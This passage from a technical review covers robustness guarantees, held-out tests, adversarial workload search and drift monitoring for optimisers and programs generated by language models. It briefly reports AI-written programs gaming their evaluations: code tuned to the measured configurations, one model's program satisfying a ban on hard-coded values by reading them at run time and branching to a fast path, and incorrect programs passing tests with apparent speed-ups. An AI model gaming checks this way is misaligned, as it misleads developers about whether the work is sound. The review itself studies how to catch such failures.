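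Even two numbers per step can be dangerous. Suppose the loss is ½az², with its minimum at zero. A gradient step of size α multiplies z by 1 − αa. If a is 1/3 in every sample problem, a step size of 3 reaches the minimum at once, so training would favour it. On a problem where a is 1, the same step size doubles the error at each step, which multiplies it by about a billion after 30 steps. A step size of 1 is safe for every a between 0 and 1, but it removes only a third of the error per step on the sample problems.

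Performance estimation finds such dangers without sampling them. The developer first states a class, for example all convex functions whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The class contains infinitely many functions, but a run of K steps depends on only a few of each function's values and gradients. Mathematicians have found finite lists of inequalities that these values and gradients must satisfy if they come from a function in the class. Searching for the worst case under those inequalities is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve. The program grows with the number of steps but not with the number of variables. Its solution is a number γ such that, for every problem in the class,

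final loss − lowest possible loss ≤ γ × (distance from start to solution)²

During training, a penalty applies whenever γ exceeds a target. The optimiser may still miss the target, so a final calculation finds the γ it achieved.

One experiment used sparse coding, the task of recovering, from noisy measurements, a signal whose entries are mostly zero. The signals had 500 entries, about 50 of them non-zero, and training aimed for a good answer within 30 steps. The table gives the mean number of steps on ordinary test problems. Nesterov's method is a standard hand-designed optimiser with momentum.

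| Optimiser | Certified γ | Steps to get within 0.01 | Steps to get within 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method | 0.010 | 27 | 60 |
| Learned, without the penalty | infinite | 18 | 22 |
| Learned, with the penalty | 0.100 | 20 | 29 |

The researchers then tripled the variance of the non-zero entries. Without the penalty, the learned optimiser diverged, and its loss ended at least 100 million times further from the minimum than at the start. With the penalty, its loss after 30 steps was one sixth as far from the minimum as that of Nesterov's method. On ordinary problems, the optimiser needed seven more steps with the penalty than without it to reach the tighter tolerance.

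The certified limit is far above the observed error. If the solution is close to the true signal, the squared distance from the starting point is about 50 on ordinary problems, so γ = 0.1 guarantees only that the loss is within about 5 of the minimum. After the shift, that figure is about 15. The certificate for Nesterov's method is ten times stronger, but the method did worse in both tests. γ is therefore a poor guide to which optimiser will do better on a particular shift. The calculation also doesn't use some helpful facts, such as the fact that every run starts from zero.

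The effect of robustness on speed varies by task. In a logistic regression experiment, the learned optimiser needed 31 steps to reach a tolerance of 0.0001 without the penalty, 39 with γ = 0.77 and 101 with γ = 0.22. Nesterov's method needed 484. For quadcopter control, the version with the stronger guarantee was faster at the tightest tolerance, taking 19 steps compared with 26.

The developer sets the limit on the shift by choosing the class, and can often check whether a new problem falls within it before running the optimiser. In sparse coding, the guarantee covers every possible set of measurements, as long as the matrix that relates signals to measurements stays the same. In logistic regression, the data matrix changes from problem to problem, and the researchers set L to the largest value in the training set. A new problem's L might exceed that value, but a short calculation would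 show this. The developer usually doesn't know the distance to the solution in advance, so the guarantee may not give a figure for the final error.

Unlike a PAC-Bayes certificate, γ doesn't depend on the sample problems, so reusing them thousands of times during a search cannot invalidate it. The same calculation would certify step sizes proposed by a language model.

### Training against nearby distributions

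Guarding against every problem in a class can make an optimiser slow on the problems it usually gets. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) train optimisers for a middle case, where the distribution of new problems may differ from that of the sample by a limited amount.

Some bounds measure the difference between training and deployment workloads by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that workloads must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every workload grows by one unit, the distance is 1. If half of them grow by two units and the rest don't change, it is also 1. Total variation counts only how many workloads change, so a tiny change in size counts as much as a huge one. The Wasserstein distance also stays finite when new workloads never occurred in training, provided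 they are a finite distance from the old ones.

Ranjan and colleagues measure the distance between runs of the optimiser. For each sample problem, they run the optimiser and record its losses, together with the inner products between its gradients and its initial error. They then calculate the highest mean loss over all sets of runs in which each run is possible for some problem in the class and the average distance from the recorded runs is at most a radius ε. They adjust the step sizes to reduce this highest mean, then repeat these steps. The method becomes ordinary training on the sample as ε approaches zero, and worst-case design over the whole class when ε is very large.

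The theorem states that if ε is large enough, the calculated mean is, with a chosen probability, an upper limit on the optimiser's true mean loss. The limit also holds for any other distribution in the class within distance ε of the sample. The distance ε must cover both sampling error and the shift, so if the sample is 0.3 from the distribution it came from, an ε of 1 is certain to cover only shifts of up to 0.7.

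The theoretical radius needed to account for sampling error is enormous unless the run is very short. Apart from smaller terms, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/q), where N is the number of sample problems and q is the number of quantities recorded per run. For gradient descent, q is 8 for one step and 89 for ten, so halving the radius takes about 256 times as many samples for one step and about 6 × 10²⁶ times as many for ten.

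Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this radius can be conservative, and they don't use it in their experiments. Instead, they try five values of ε between 0.01 and 10 and keep the one with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. The chosen value may be smaller than the theorem requires. The validation problems also come from the original distribution, so this choice gives no information about how large a shift to expect.

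The sparse-coding experiment raised the typical size of the non-zero entries by 50%. The next table shows the gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss. The first two optimisers take 15 steps with learned step sizes. Line search, a hand-designed method, tries several step sizes on each problem and keeps one that reduces the loss enough.

| Optimiser | Mean gap, ordinary problems | Median gap, shifted problems | Mean gap, shifted problems |
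|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.079 | 0.78 | 6 million |
| Robust training | 0.089 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Line search, equal computing budget | 0.099 | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| Line search, 15 steps | 0.013 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Robust training raised the mean gap on ordinary problems by 13% but prevented extremely large gaps on the shifted ones. The median barely shows this benefit, because the ordinary optimiser does almost as well as the robust one on a typical shifted problem. On a tenth of the shifted problems, however, the ordinary optimiser's gap exceeds 4 million. Increasing the number of steps in ordinary training from 5 to 10 to 15 raised the mean gap on shifted problems from 34 to about 5,400 to 6 million, while the gap on ordinary problems kept falling.

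Pure worst-case design was safe but slow. After 15 steps, about 1% of the shifted problems were within a 5% tolerance of the minimum, compared with 99% for robust training and 64% for ordinary training.

Line search is a strong alternative to the robust optimiser. With the same number of matrix multiplications, it did slightly worse on ordinary problems and about half as well on shifted ones. But when it was allowed 15 full steps, which took about 22% more multiplications on ordinary problems, its gap on those problems was almost seven times smaller than the robust optimiser's. A developer who can spare the extra computation may not need a learned optimiser for this task. On logistic regression, where line search uses the same number of multiplications per step, the robust optimiser did better.

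A certificate for the loss used in training would be much weaker than these results. To make training easier, Ranjan and colleagues use a loss that adds up the gaps after all 15 steps, with less weight on the early ones. The first step has a weight of about 0.23. Even optimisers trained for a single step leave a mean gap of about 22, so the first step alone contributes about 5 to the total. The total is a valid upper limit on the final gap, but it is more than 50 times the observed value of 0.089. A developer could get a tighter limit by repeating the calculation after training for only the last step.

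The logistic regression experiment went beyond what the theorem covers. Multiplying the data by 1.25 raised L, the limit on how fast the gradient changes, to between 0.91 and 1.20, above the class's maximum of 0.80. The robust optimiser still solved every shifted problem to a tolerance of 0.001 after 15 steps, while the ordinary one solved 8%. On the original problems, the robust optimiser solved 97% and the ordinary one 100%. This is good evidence that robust training helps, but the certificate doesn't explain the result, since no radius would have brought the shifted problems into the class.

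The developer has to choose the radius ε, which is hard. An engineer may know that signals could become 50% stronger, but ε measures differences between gradients, losses and distances within a run, and these depend on the learned step sizes. Checking whether a shift stayed within the radius is no easier, because the records include the distance to the exact solution, so the developer would have to solve the new problems first. It is easier to check whether the new problems belong to the class, as with performance estimation.

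Training is also slow. One update for the 15-step sparse-coding optimiser took 14.7 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for ordinary training. Once trained, the optimiser runs at the same speed per step as any other gradient method with fixed step sizes.

### Estimating the shift from data

A developer can try to measure the shift instead of guessing a limit on it. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, do this for prediction models, which could include a surrogate that predicts a program's running time. They point out that many earlier bounds compare an input's correct answer in the source with its correct answer in the target. If an input never occurs in the source, it has no correct answer there, so the comparison is undefined and nobody can estimate it.

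They solve this by comparing different inputs. Optimal transport pairs old workloads with new ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. The developer can then compare the results for each pair, even if no workload occurs in both groups. For a surrogate's absolute error, the triangle inequality gives

error on new workloads ≤ error on old workloads + s × D + R

Here D is the average distance between partners, R is the average difference between their true running times, and s is the most the surrogate's prediction can change per unit of distance. Suppose the old error is 0.02 seconds, the average distance is 3 units, the prediction changes by at most 0.01 seconds per unit, and partners' true times differ by 0.05 seconds on average. The new error is then at most 0.10 seconds. Chen and Xia extend the idea to noisy results and many other measures of error.

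They use entropic transport, which adds a term that favours spreading each workload's weight over many partners. This makes the pairing unique and quick to compute. But it pairs every old workload with every new one to some extent, so the measured shift is usually above zero even if nothing has changed. With many input features, the standard estimate of the distance is also too high, and Chen and Xia provide a correction.

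The method gives the right answer in the earlier row-length example, where the old lengths were multiples of 256 and each new length was one shorter, a distance of 1. Let the result be 0 for correct output and 1 for wrong output, and let the developer's rule again predict correct output everywhere. The prediction never changes, so s is 0. R is 0 for a sound program and 1 for the faulty one, so the bounds on the error are 0% and 100% respectively.

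However, the developer can calculate R only by running the program on the new lengths, and those runs would reveal the fault anyway. Anyone with enough measured results from the new workloads can calculate the surrogate's error directly. The bound is more useful for diagnosing the cause of the error. A large D suggests that the surrogate needs training data from unfamiliar workloads, while a large R with a small D suggests that similar workloads now behave differently.

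Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy needs no target labels because it uses a critic in their place. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. The bound on target error is then 5% plus the 17-point difference, or 22%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

This doesn't affect performance on ordinary inputs, because the classifier doesn't change. The developer gets the size of the shift from the data, but still has to assume that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the critic does.

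### Why generated programs get few of these guarantees

Performance estimation depends on facts about convex functions that have no equivalent for arbitrary programs, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Ranjan and colleagues' training method also adjusts only the numerical coefficients in a fixed update rule, so it can't handle optimisers that use a learned network, such as Celo2, or systems that choose among several optimisers.

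Bounds based on distance need a limit on how fast performance can change between similar workloads. A developer can calculate such a limit for a surrogate from the network's weights, but it applies only to the surrogate's predictions, not to the program's actual performance. Sarkar's softmax program and GPT-5.5's Fourier transform both get abruptly worse at certain input lengths, so a developer could not knowingly set a correct limit for either program without already having found the fault.

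Density-ratio and total-variation bounds apply to generated programs because they require no knowledge of the code, but they help little with entirely new workloads. In Gallego's experiments, the held-out configuration never appeared in the search, so the density ratio is infinite and the total-variation distance is 1, its maximum. The bound on the running time is then the longest time possible.

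These bounds work much better when the workloads come from a known list and only their frequencies change. For example, a developer who measures a program separately on each of the 440 shapes in Yang and colleagues' benchmark can calculate its mean time for any mix of those shapes. That mean can't exceed the mean time for the slowest shape. The guarantee doesn't cover a customer's shape that isn't on the list, but the developer can detect such a shape by checking the list.

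Another option is to let the search change only the parts of a program that someone can analyse. Performance estimation can certify the result when a language model only chooses step sizes for a standard gradient method, but usually not when the model rewrites the whole method. The restriction may exclude the fastest designs, so the developer has to decide how much speed to give up for the guarantee.

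## Testing a design before it is used

For most generated programs, nobody can calculate a useful bound in advance, so developers must rely on tests. A held-out gate is a test run once, on the final design, using workloads that were kept out of the search. A single failure refutes the claim that the design works on every input, but passing the test is very weak evidence for that claim.

### What a held-out gate can establish

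Suppose the developer draws test workloads at random from those the design will handle in use. A design that fails on a share q of workloads in use passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In the earlier two-workload example, 20 random tests missed type B, the slow 5% of workloads, 36% of the time. It takes 59 tests to include at least one type B workload with 95% probability, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

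When all n tests pass, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for q gives the limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

| Tests passed without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the design fails one of the tests, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

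The developer has to compare the design with the baseline on each workload separately, because one slow result among 59 still leaves the average time well below the baseline's. The developer also has to repeat a slow measurement before counting it as a failure, because timings are noisy. Gallego took the median of ten timed runs and repeated the whole measurement three times.

The arithmetic assumes that the developer tests only one design. Suppose 20 searches each produce a design that fails on 5% of workloads, and the developer gives each design its own 59 tests. The chance that at least one design passes all its tests is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 117 tests per design.

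Testing takes fewer runs when the developer already suspects a particular type of workload. Showing that a design fails on at most 5% of type B workloads takes 59 tests on type B alone, all without a failure. Drawing workloads at random from the full mix would take about 1,180 tests to include 59 of type B.

### Choosing the test workloads

Developers often have no random sample of future workloads, so they choose tests that seem likely to expose faults. This doesn't give a failure rate, but it can reveal faults with far fewer tests. A single configuration per task would be almost worthless as a random sample, but Gallego's gate caught 16 of 53 winning programs with one because he had deliberately made it different.

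A good test varies something the search could not have tuned for. In the magnetism task, the search measured grids whose sides were powers of two, and GPT-5.5 wrote special code for those sizes. The held-out grid had a side of 1,536, which is not a power of two, so the program fell back on code that the search had never tuned. Gallego says the test caught the program because of this choice of size.

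Hiding a test setting is ineffective if the setting comes from a short public list. In a hashing task, Gallego removed the held-out setting from the description, but a model could still guess it because it was a standard width, 256 bits. He found that changing the distribution of the data, or how heavily a program uses one of its subroutines, made for more reliable tests.

The test should measure both speed and correctness. Gallego found nine programs that were tuned for the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, all nine gave correct output but eight were slower than the original, so a correctness test alone would have passed them all. Measuring speed alone is also misleading. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of apparent speed-ups of up to 50× from incorrect programs that had passed their tests.

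Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for a test that each design must pass before use. The sumcheck task description forbade building configuration values into the program as constants. Opus's program satisfied this rule by reading the value at run time, then branching to its fast path. Searching the program text for such branches takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would have missed the slowdown in Opus's binary-field program, which has no such branch.

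Developers should also record why each failure occurred, because the cause determines what repair, if any, is needed. A neglected general path needs more work, but a program that already runs at the hardware's limit does not. After a repair, developers can rerun the failed workload to check that the fault doesn't return, but the next gate needs new workloads.

### Searching for bad workloads

An adversarial instance search looks for workloads on which a design performs badly. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, built one into a system that evolves bin-packing rules. A language model writes and revises the rules, starting from five sequences of 5,000 items with Weibull-distributed sizes. Every five rounds, the adversarial search, which doesn't use a language model, looks for a sequence on which the current best rule wastes the most bins.

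This second search describes each candidate sequence by 18 numbers. Nine of them set the mix of nine basic distributions, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate clusters. The others adjust the shapes of these distributions and change the number of items by up to 10%. The search starts with eight random candidates, keeps the four on which the rule performs worst, and recombines and alters them over four generations. The system adds the sequence with the worst result to the evaluation set and rescores all its rules on the larger set. Rules that perform well on the new sequence therefore move up the ranking, and the language model uses those as its starting point.

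Without a limit, the search could choose sequences that no user would ever send. RAISE finds the original sequence b closest to the candidate p and measures their distance d, the average absolute difference between their entries. If d is greater than a chosen radius ε, it moves the candidate back towards b:

new candidate = b + (ε/d) × (p − b)

The main results use ε = 0.002. If the entries are the shares of items of each size from 1 to 200, this allows up to 20% of the items to change size, and an ε of 0.01 would allow any change at all.

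Liu and colleagues tested the rules on five other distributions of item sizes, with four bin capacities. The table gives the average percentage of bins used beyond the lower bound. EoH-S is a version of Evolution of Heuristics that trains on 128 varied sequences.

| Rule | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 2.65 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 7.92 | 4.66 | 3.78 |
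| EoH-S | 3.09 | 1.82 | 1.47 |
| RAISE | 2.70 | 1.72 | 1.43 |

RAISE avoided most of the losses that Evolution of Heuristics suffered on the shifted workloads. But it beat Best-Fit, which needs no search, by only about a quarter of a percentage point on the longer sequences, and did slightly worse on the shortest. In job scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE beat Evolution of Heuristics by only 0.1% to 1.2%, except with the largest fleet, where it was 0.1% worse.

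Liu and colleagues' claim that existing methods get up to 19 times worse under shift is misleading. The only calculation behind that number compares Evolution of Heuristics with RAISE on one distribution (5.30% against 0.27%), not either method with its own performance before the shift. They also say that RAISE remains competitive on the original distribution, but give no bin-packing scores for that distribution.

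It is unclear how much the limit on the search contributes. On sequences of 5,000 items with a capacity of 200, the average excess was 2.86% at ε = 0.001, 1.67% at 0.002, 2.02% at 0.005 and 1.93% at 0.01. The main results use 0.002, the value that did best on these shifted test sequences, so they may somewhat overstate the system's performance. The paper also reports two experiments with almost the same description, removing the step that pulls candidates back, but with very different results. The average excess over all sizes was 2.01% in one and 5.96% in the other, compared with 1.95% for the full system and 3.60% with no adversarial search.

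During the search, Evolution of Heuristics runs its rules on about 5,000 sequences in total, RAISE on about 17,880 and EoH-S on about 128,000. The language model costs little, about $1.80 for each of the three methods.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) searches for workloads on which two designs perform differently. One of its tasks is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For each pair of designs, a language model writes a small program that generates and alters maps of cities. The system runs both designs on 50 maps, keeps the maps on which the first design does worst relative to the second, alters them and repeats, for up to ten rounds. It then searches for maps that favour the first design.

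MOSAIC's limit is much looser than RAISE's. MOSAIC places each map in a grid of 470 cells according to two features: the share of intercity distances that are distinct, and the number of groups that form when each city points to its three nearest neighbours. The range of each feature follows from its definition and the number of cities, so nothing keeps the new maps close to the original ones.

The system then uses the maps to improve the rules. A decision tree, a chain of simple tests on the two features, finds where each rule wins. Each cell stores a few maps and the rule that does best on them. The language model compares the two rules, explains what makes each one succeed, and uses the explanations to write new rules, some aimed at cells that have seen few improvements. The system produces a small set of complementary rules, and the user runs all of them and keeps the best answer.

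Gungordu and colleagues started from random maps of 50 cities and tested on four kinds of map with up to 200 cities. With five rules written by GPT-5-nano, the best trip at 200 cities was on average 11.0% longer than the reference solution, compared with 14.1% for the best competing system. At 50 cities, the figures were 5.0% and 5.5%.

The adversarial maps account for only a modest part of this performance. In separate experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the average excess length was 9.57% for the full system and 10.24% when it used only its original maps. Removing the step that adapts single rules to particular cells raised the average to 15.28%. Comparing one pair of rules can take about 2,200 runs, although the search can often stop early.

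### When the search finds nothing

Finding a bad workload proves that a design can fail, but not that it will fail often. A search that finds none proves much less. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the search doesn't draw its candidates at random from the workloads in use. RAISE also tries only 32 candidates each time it looks for a bad sequence.

If MOSAIC finds no map on which one rule matches the other, it nevertheless treats this as proof that none exists, and gives the winner all the loser's cells without running the winner on the maps stored there. Gungordu and colleagues' own results show why this is risky. They gave several map generators the same budget of 5,000 runs and measured the gap between the best and worst of five standard rules on the resulting maps. The average gap was 537 to 554 percentage points for three older generators and 744 for MOSAIC's. A developer using one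 of the older generators would have missed many of the harder maps.

Evolutionary searches also work by making bad workloads gradually worse, so they need an early sign of a problem. The padding fault in Sarkar's softmax program gives no such sign, and a search that changed the numbers in the rows but not the length of the rows would never find it. Likewise, changing the input size would not have revealed the wrong constant in Gemini's lookup program.

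To rule out bad workloads, a method must cover every case, for example by testing every shape on a fixed list or, for some optimisers, by using performance estimation.

### Testing the whole system

A design that passes its own tests can still fail once it becomes part of a larger system. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with GPU programs. Five AI agents rewrote 132 parts of 11 AI models, ranging from single operations to whole layers, for Nvidia's B200 GPU. In isolated tests, four of the agents achieved average speed-ups of 1.6× to 6.6× over the programs that production software already uses, depending on the agent and the size of the part.

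Some of these programs failed when they were combined. The agents had produced 71 winning layers, each tested with the standard programs inside it. When Oliaro and colleagues replaced those inner programs with the agents' own winners, 26 of the layers gave wrong results. The main section of the image model YOLOv10 still worked, but its speed-up fell from 30.3× to 7.2×. Writing the layers on top of inner programs that were already final produced 80 correct winning layers instead of 45.

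Oliaro and colleagues next put the winning programs into the full models and ran real requests. Correctness is difficult to judge in this test because two correct runs of a language model can give different text. They therefore ran the production version twice and used the difference between the two runs to set the allowed deviation. They tested 110 combinations of five agents, two ways of writing the programs and 11 models, and only 22 (20%) ran correctly without changes.

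Most of the failures came from conditions that the isolated tests did not reproduce. Production software often passes a model through a compiler that has to follow every step. Some of the agents' programs called C++ code that the compiler could not follow, and others assumed a fixed batch size, although the number of requests processed together varies in use. Other programs crashed on untested input sizes. Compiler conflicts and untested sizes explain 86% of the cases in which Oliaro and colleagues had to remove a program and could identify the cause.

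The isolated tests were more thorough than most. They used input sizes recorded from the real models, but covered only 582 of the about 87,700 distinct cases in those recordings. A few sets of programs passed every isolated test and ran without crashing, yet ruined the output. One set made the image generator FLUX produce only textures.

After the faulty programs were removed, the average speed-up of the full models was between 0.96× and 1.25×. This is lower than 6.6× partly because only some parts of each model were rewritten. If a part that takes 20% of the running time becomes 6.6 times as fast, the whole model becomes only 1.2 times as fast. The largest gains, such as 2.2× on YOLOv10, came where the rewritten parts took up most of the running time. Language models stayed within 6% of their production speed. The 1.25× figure combines waiting time, which the best set of programs cut by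 a factor of 1.44, with the number of requests handled per second, which rose by only 8%.

Isolated scores even ranked the agents wrongly. On those scores, Anthropic's Claude Code matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level, in both average speed-up and number of correct programs. But KDA's programs worked in all 11 full models after repairs, while Claude Code's best set worked in seven. KDA uses the same Claude model but adds planning and review steps, which did not give it higher isolated scores than Claude Code.

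These results come from one type of GPU, and the speed-ups after repairs may be slightly optimistic. Oliaro and colleagues removed programs until each model ran correctly, so the end-to-end test helped select the programs that remained. They then measured speed on workloads from the same model, and their averages leave out models that still failed.

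## Detecting unfamiliar workloads in use

Tests before release cover only the workloads available at the time, so developers also need to monitor designs in use. A monitor can check whether a workload is unusual, whether the mix of workloads has changed, and whether performance has fallen. Any one of these can happen without the other two. The table shows this with three made-up events for the design in the two-workload example, whose mean time is 0.52 when 5% of workloads are type B.

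| Event | Unusual workload | Changed mix | Worse performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sends one very rare job, and the design handles it well | yes | no | no |
| Type B falls from 5% to 1% of workloads, and the mean time falls to 0.37 | no | yes | no |
| A driver update doubles the design's running times, and the mean rises to 1.03 | no | no | yes |

A monitor that checks only the descriptions of workloads could raise two needless alarms here, and it would miss the one real problem. Conversely, an observer who records only successes and failures can miss a change in conditions. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that keeps the same small failure rate while its lighting, background and objects all change.

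### Scoring single workloads

The simplest novelty score is the distance from a new workload to the nearest one in the original sample, with each workload represented as a list of numbers, such as its sizes and settings. The developer sets the alarm level using a separate set of familiar workloads, for instance so that 5% of them exceed it. For a density score, the developer fits a probability distribution to the sample, and the alarm goes off when a new workload falls where the density is very low.

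Another score measures how much several surrogates disagree. The developer trains them on different parts of the data, or from different random starting points, and treats a workload as unfamiliar when their predictions differ widely. This fails when all the surrogates make the same mistake. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curved score, lines fitted to different random halves of the data would all predict about 4.5 at x = 3, where the true score is −3.

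A distance score can also both miss faults and raise false alarms for the same program, as it would for the one with the padding fault in the row-length example. A row of 255 numbers is one away from a tested length, so it raises no alarm, but the output is wrong. The score would raise an alarm for a row of 51,200 numbers because it is far from any tested length, even though the output is right because the row fills its blocks exactly.

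Most novelty alarms are false if unfamiliar workloads are rare. If a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 workloads a day and one is unfamiliar, it raises about 50 false alarms a day and at most one correct alarm. A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar workloads.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) concludes that a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs in some scenarios, but that there may be no single algorithm that works in all of them. One obstacle is that a monitor may record too little information. For example, a monitor that records only the number of points in Gallego's bucket task can't distinguish the uneven held-out workload from an ordinary one, whatever score it uses.

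Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the size needed may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether the sample is large enough.

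### Detecting a change in the mix

A change in the mix may be invisible in any single workload but clear in a few dozen. If type B rises from 5% to 20% of workloads, the mean time of the learned design rises from 0.52 to 1.07, slightly worse than the baseline's 1. A monitor that can recognise type B only has to count. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing the rise, the usual normal approximation gives

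n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / (0.20 − 0.05)]² ≈ 34

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% and 10% of the time. Because counts are whole numbers, the exact answer is slightly higher. The monitor needs 38 workloads and should raise an alarm if five or more are of type B. Smaller changes take many more workloads to detect, about 220 for a rise from 5% to 10% by the same formula.

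A developer who doesn't know what to count can use a more general two-sample test to compare the old workloads with the recent ones. One version trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and checks whether it does better than guessing on workloads it wasn't trained on. No such test detects every change quickly. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases.

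Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. A monitor that runs a test at the 5% significance level on each new batch of 34 workloads has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 batches. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

Conformal test martingales are a family of sequential tests that work like a gambler betting that something has changed. The monitor first scores how strange each new workload is, for example by the error in the surrogate's prediction of its running time. It then calculates a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score (with ties broken at random). If the new score is larger than all 99 earlier ones, the p-value is at most 0.01. While nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0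 and 1.

The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, in the simplest strategy, multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each workload. With evenly spread p-values, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If strange workloads become more common, the p-values tend to be small and the stake grows. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen level c. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, or 1% when c = 100. Detection takes time, because even p-values close to zero take 12 workloads to raise the stake from 1 to 100.

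The p-values are spread evenly only if the order of the workloads carries no information. A data centre that runs its largest jobs every night breaks this condition, so the monitor may raise alarms even though the routine has not changed.

### Monitors that adapt to harmless changes

An ordinary martingale also raises an alarm when the mix changes harmlessly. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a weighted version that runs two martingales side by side. One checks only the inputs, using the distance to the nearest earlier input. When its stake passes a set level, a classifier estimates the density ratios between new and old inputs. The other martingale, which checks prediction errors, then uses these ratios to give old inputs that resemble the new ones more weight in its p-values.

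If the weights account for the change, the p-values stay evenly spread and there is no alarm. An alarm from the main martingale means either that the same inputs now give different results or that the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. If the input martingale has detected no change in the inputs, the first cause is probably the right one.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on 3,000 medical spending records, with a harmless change in the mix of cases after the 500th. The ordinary martingale, unlike the weighted one, raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals had become more reliable. On photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when a minority of the images were slightly too bright, but it did when 70% were severely affected.

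The experiments also measured how quickly the monitors detected that the same inputs had begun to give different results. The table compares the weighted martingale with an earlier sequential test that tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1%.

| Data | Mean delay, weighted martingale (cases) | Mean delay, earlier test (cases) |
|---|---|---|
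| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage is smaller under a weaker guarantee that limits only the average rate of false alarms. On the bicycle data, the martingale method then took 156 cases and the best earlier method took 154, although the earlier method needs far more computing time.

The guarantee requires that the next observation not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on which values occurred. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with only three observations. They say that it holds in their experimental setting, so the results remain valid, but workloads that arrive in bursts could violate it.

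When a monitor of this kind raises no alarm, the predictions are still reliable, but the design may no longer be fast. If the surrogate predicts the running times of types A and B equally well, its errors look the same whether type B makes up 5% or 50% of workloads. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, even though the design is now more than twice as slow as the baseline.

### Testing performance directly

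Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, test for a fall in performance instead of novelty. They train a robot's control program with a PAC-Bayes bound on its average cost, where the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. Unlike McAllester's bound, theirs covers the single program they deploy. They then run the program n times in its new surroundings. If the measured average exceeds the bound by τ, and the bound itself holds, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a result this bad without a real deterioration to

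exp(−2nτ²)

In one experiment, a robot arm was trained to pick up 500 simulated mugs, with a bound of 10% on its failure rate. When bowls replaced the mugs, the test raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. Two failures in a row would lower the test's p-value to 3.9%.

They also tested the method on a drone that had to avoid obstacles, comparing it with two novelty detectors that rely on a network's confidence. All the detectors performed similarly when the new surroundings made the task harder. But the novelty detectors also raised alarms about changes that had no effect on the drone's performance. The performance test can also show, with a limited error rate, that the new surroundings are no harder than the old ones. When the difference is small, the result is inconclusive.

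Such a test detects a change sooner when the bound is tighter. The earlier bound for the two-workload design, based on 7,100 sample workloads, was 0.92, while the design's actual mean was 0.52. If type B rises to 50% and the time-out is 4, about 16 workloads are enough to show at the 5% level that the design no longer meets the bound. If type B rises only to 20%, the new mean of 1.07 is barely above the bound, and the test needs about 1,070 workloads. Counting how often type B occurs would detect this smaller rise with 34 workloads, but only a developer who already suspected type B would know to count it.

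The test requires a performance measurement for every run. Running times are easy to log, but judging whether an output is correct usually requires a reference answer. The learned design's running times also don't show whether it still beats the baseline. If every job doubles in size, both designs slow down, and the alarm may go off even though the learned design is still the better choice. If the new jobs happen to suit the baseline, the learned design may become the slower of the two even though its own running times stay the same.

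To find out, the developer has to run the baseline as well. Doing this for every workload would more than cancel the saving, because the total would be 0.52 + 1 = 1.52 per workload, compared with 1 for the baseline alone. Running the baseline on a random 1% of workloads adds an average of 0.01 per workload, or about 2% of the 0.48 saved. The comparison also identifies type B workloads without a prior definition, because they are the ones on which the learned design does worse than the baseline. But the check is slow, because collecting 34 comparisons at that rate takes about 3,400 workloads.

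### Estimating accuracy without measured results

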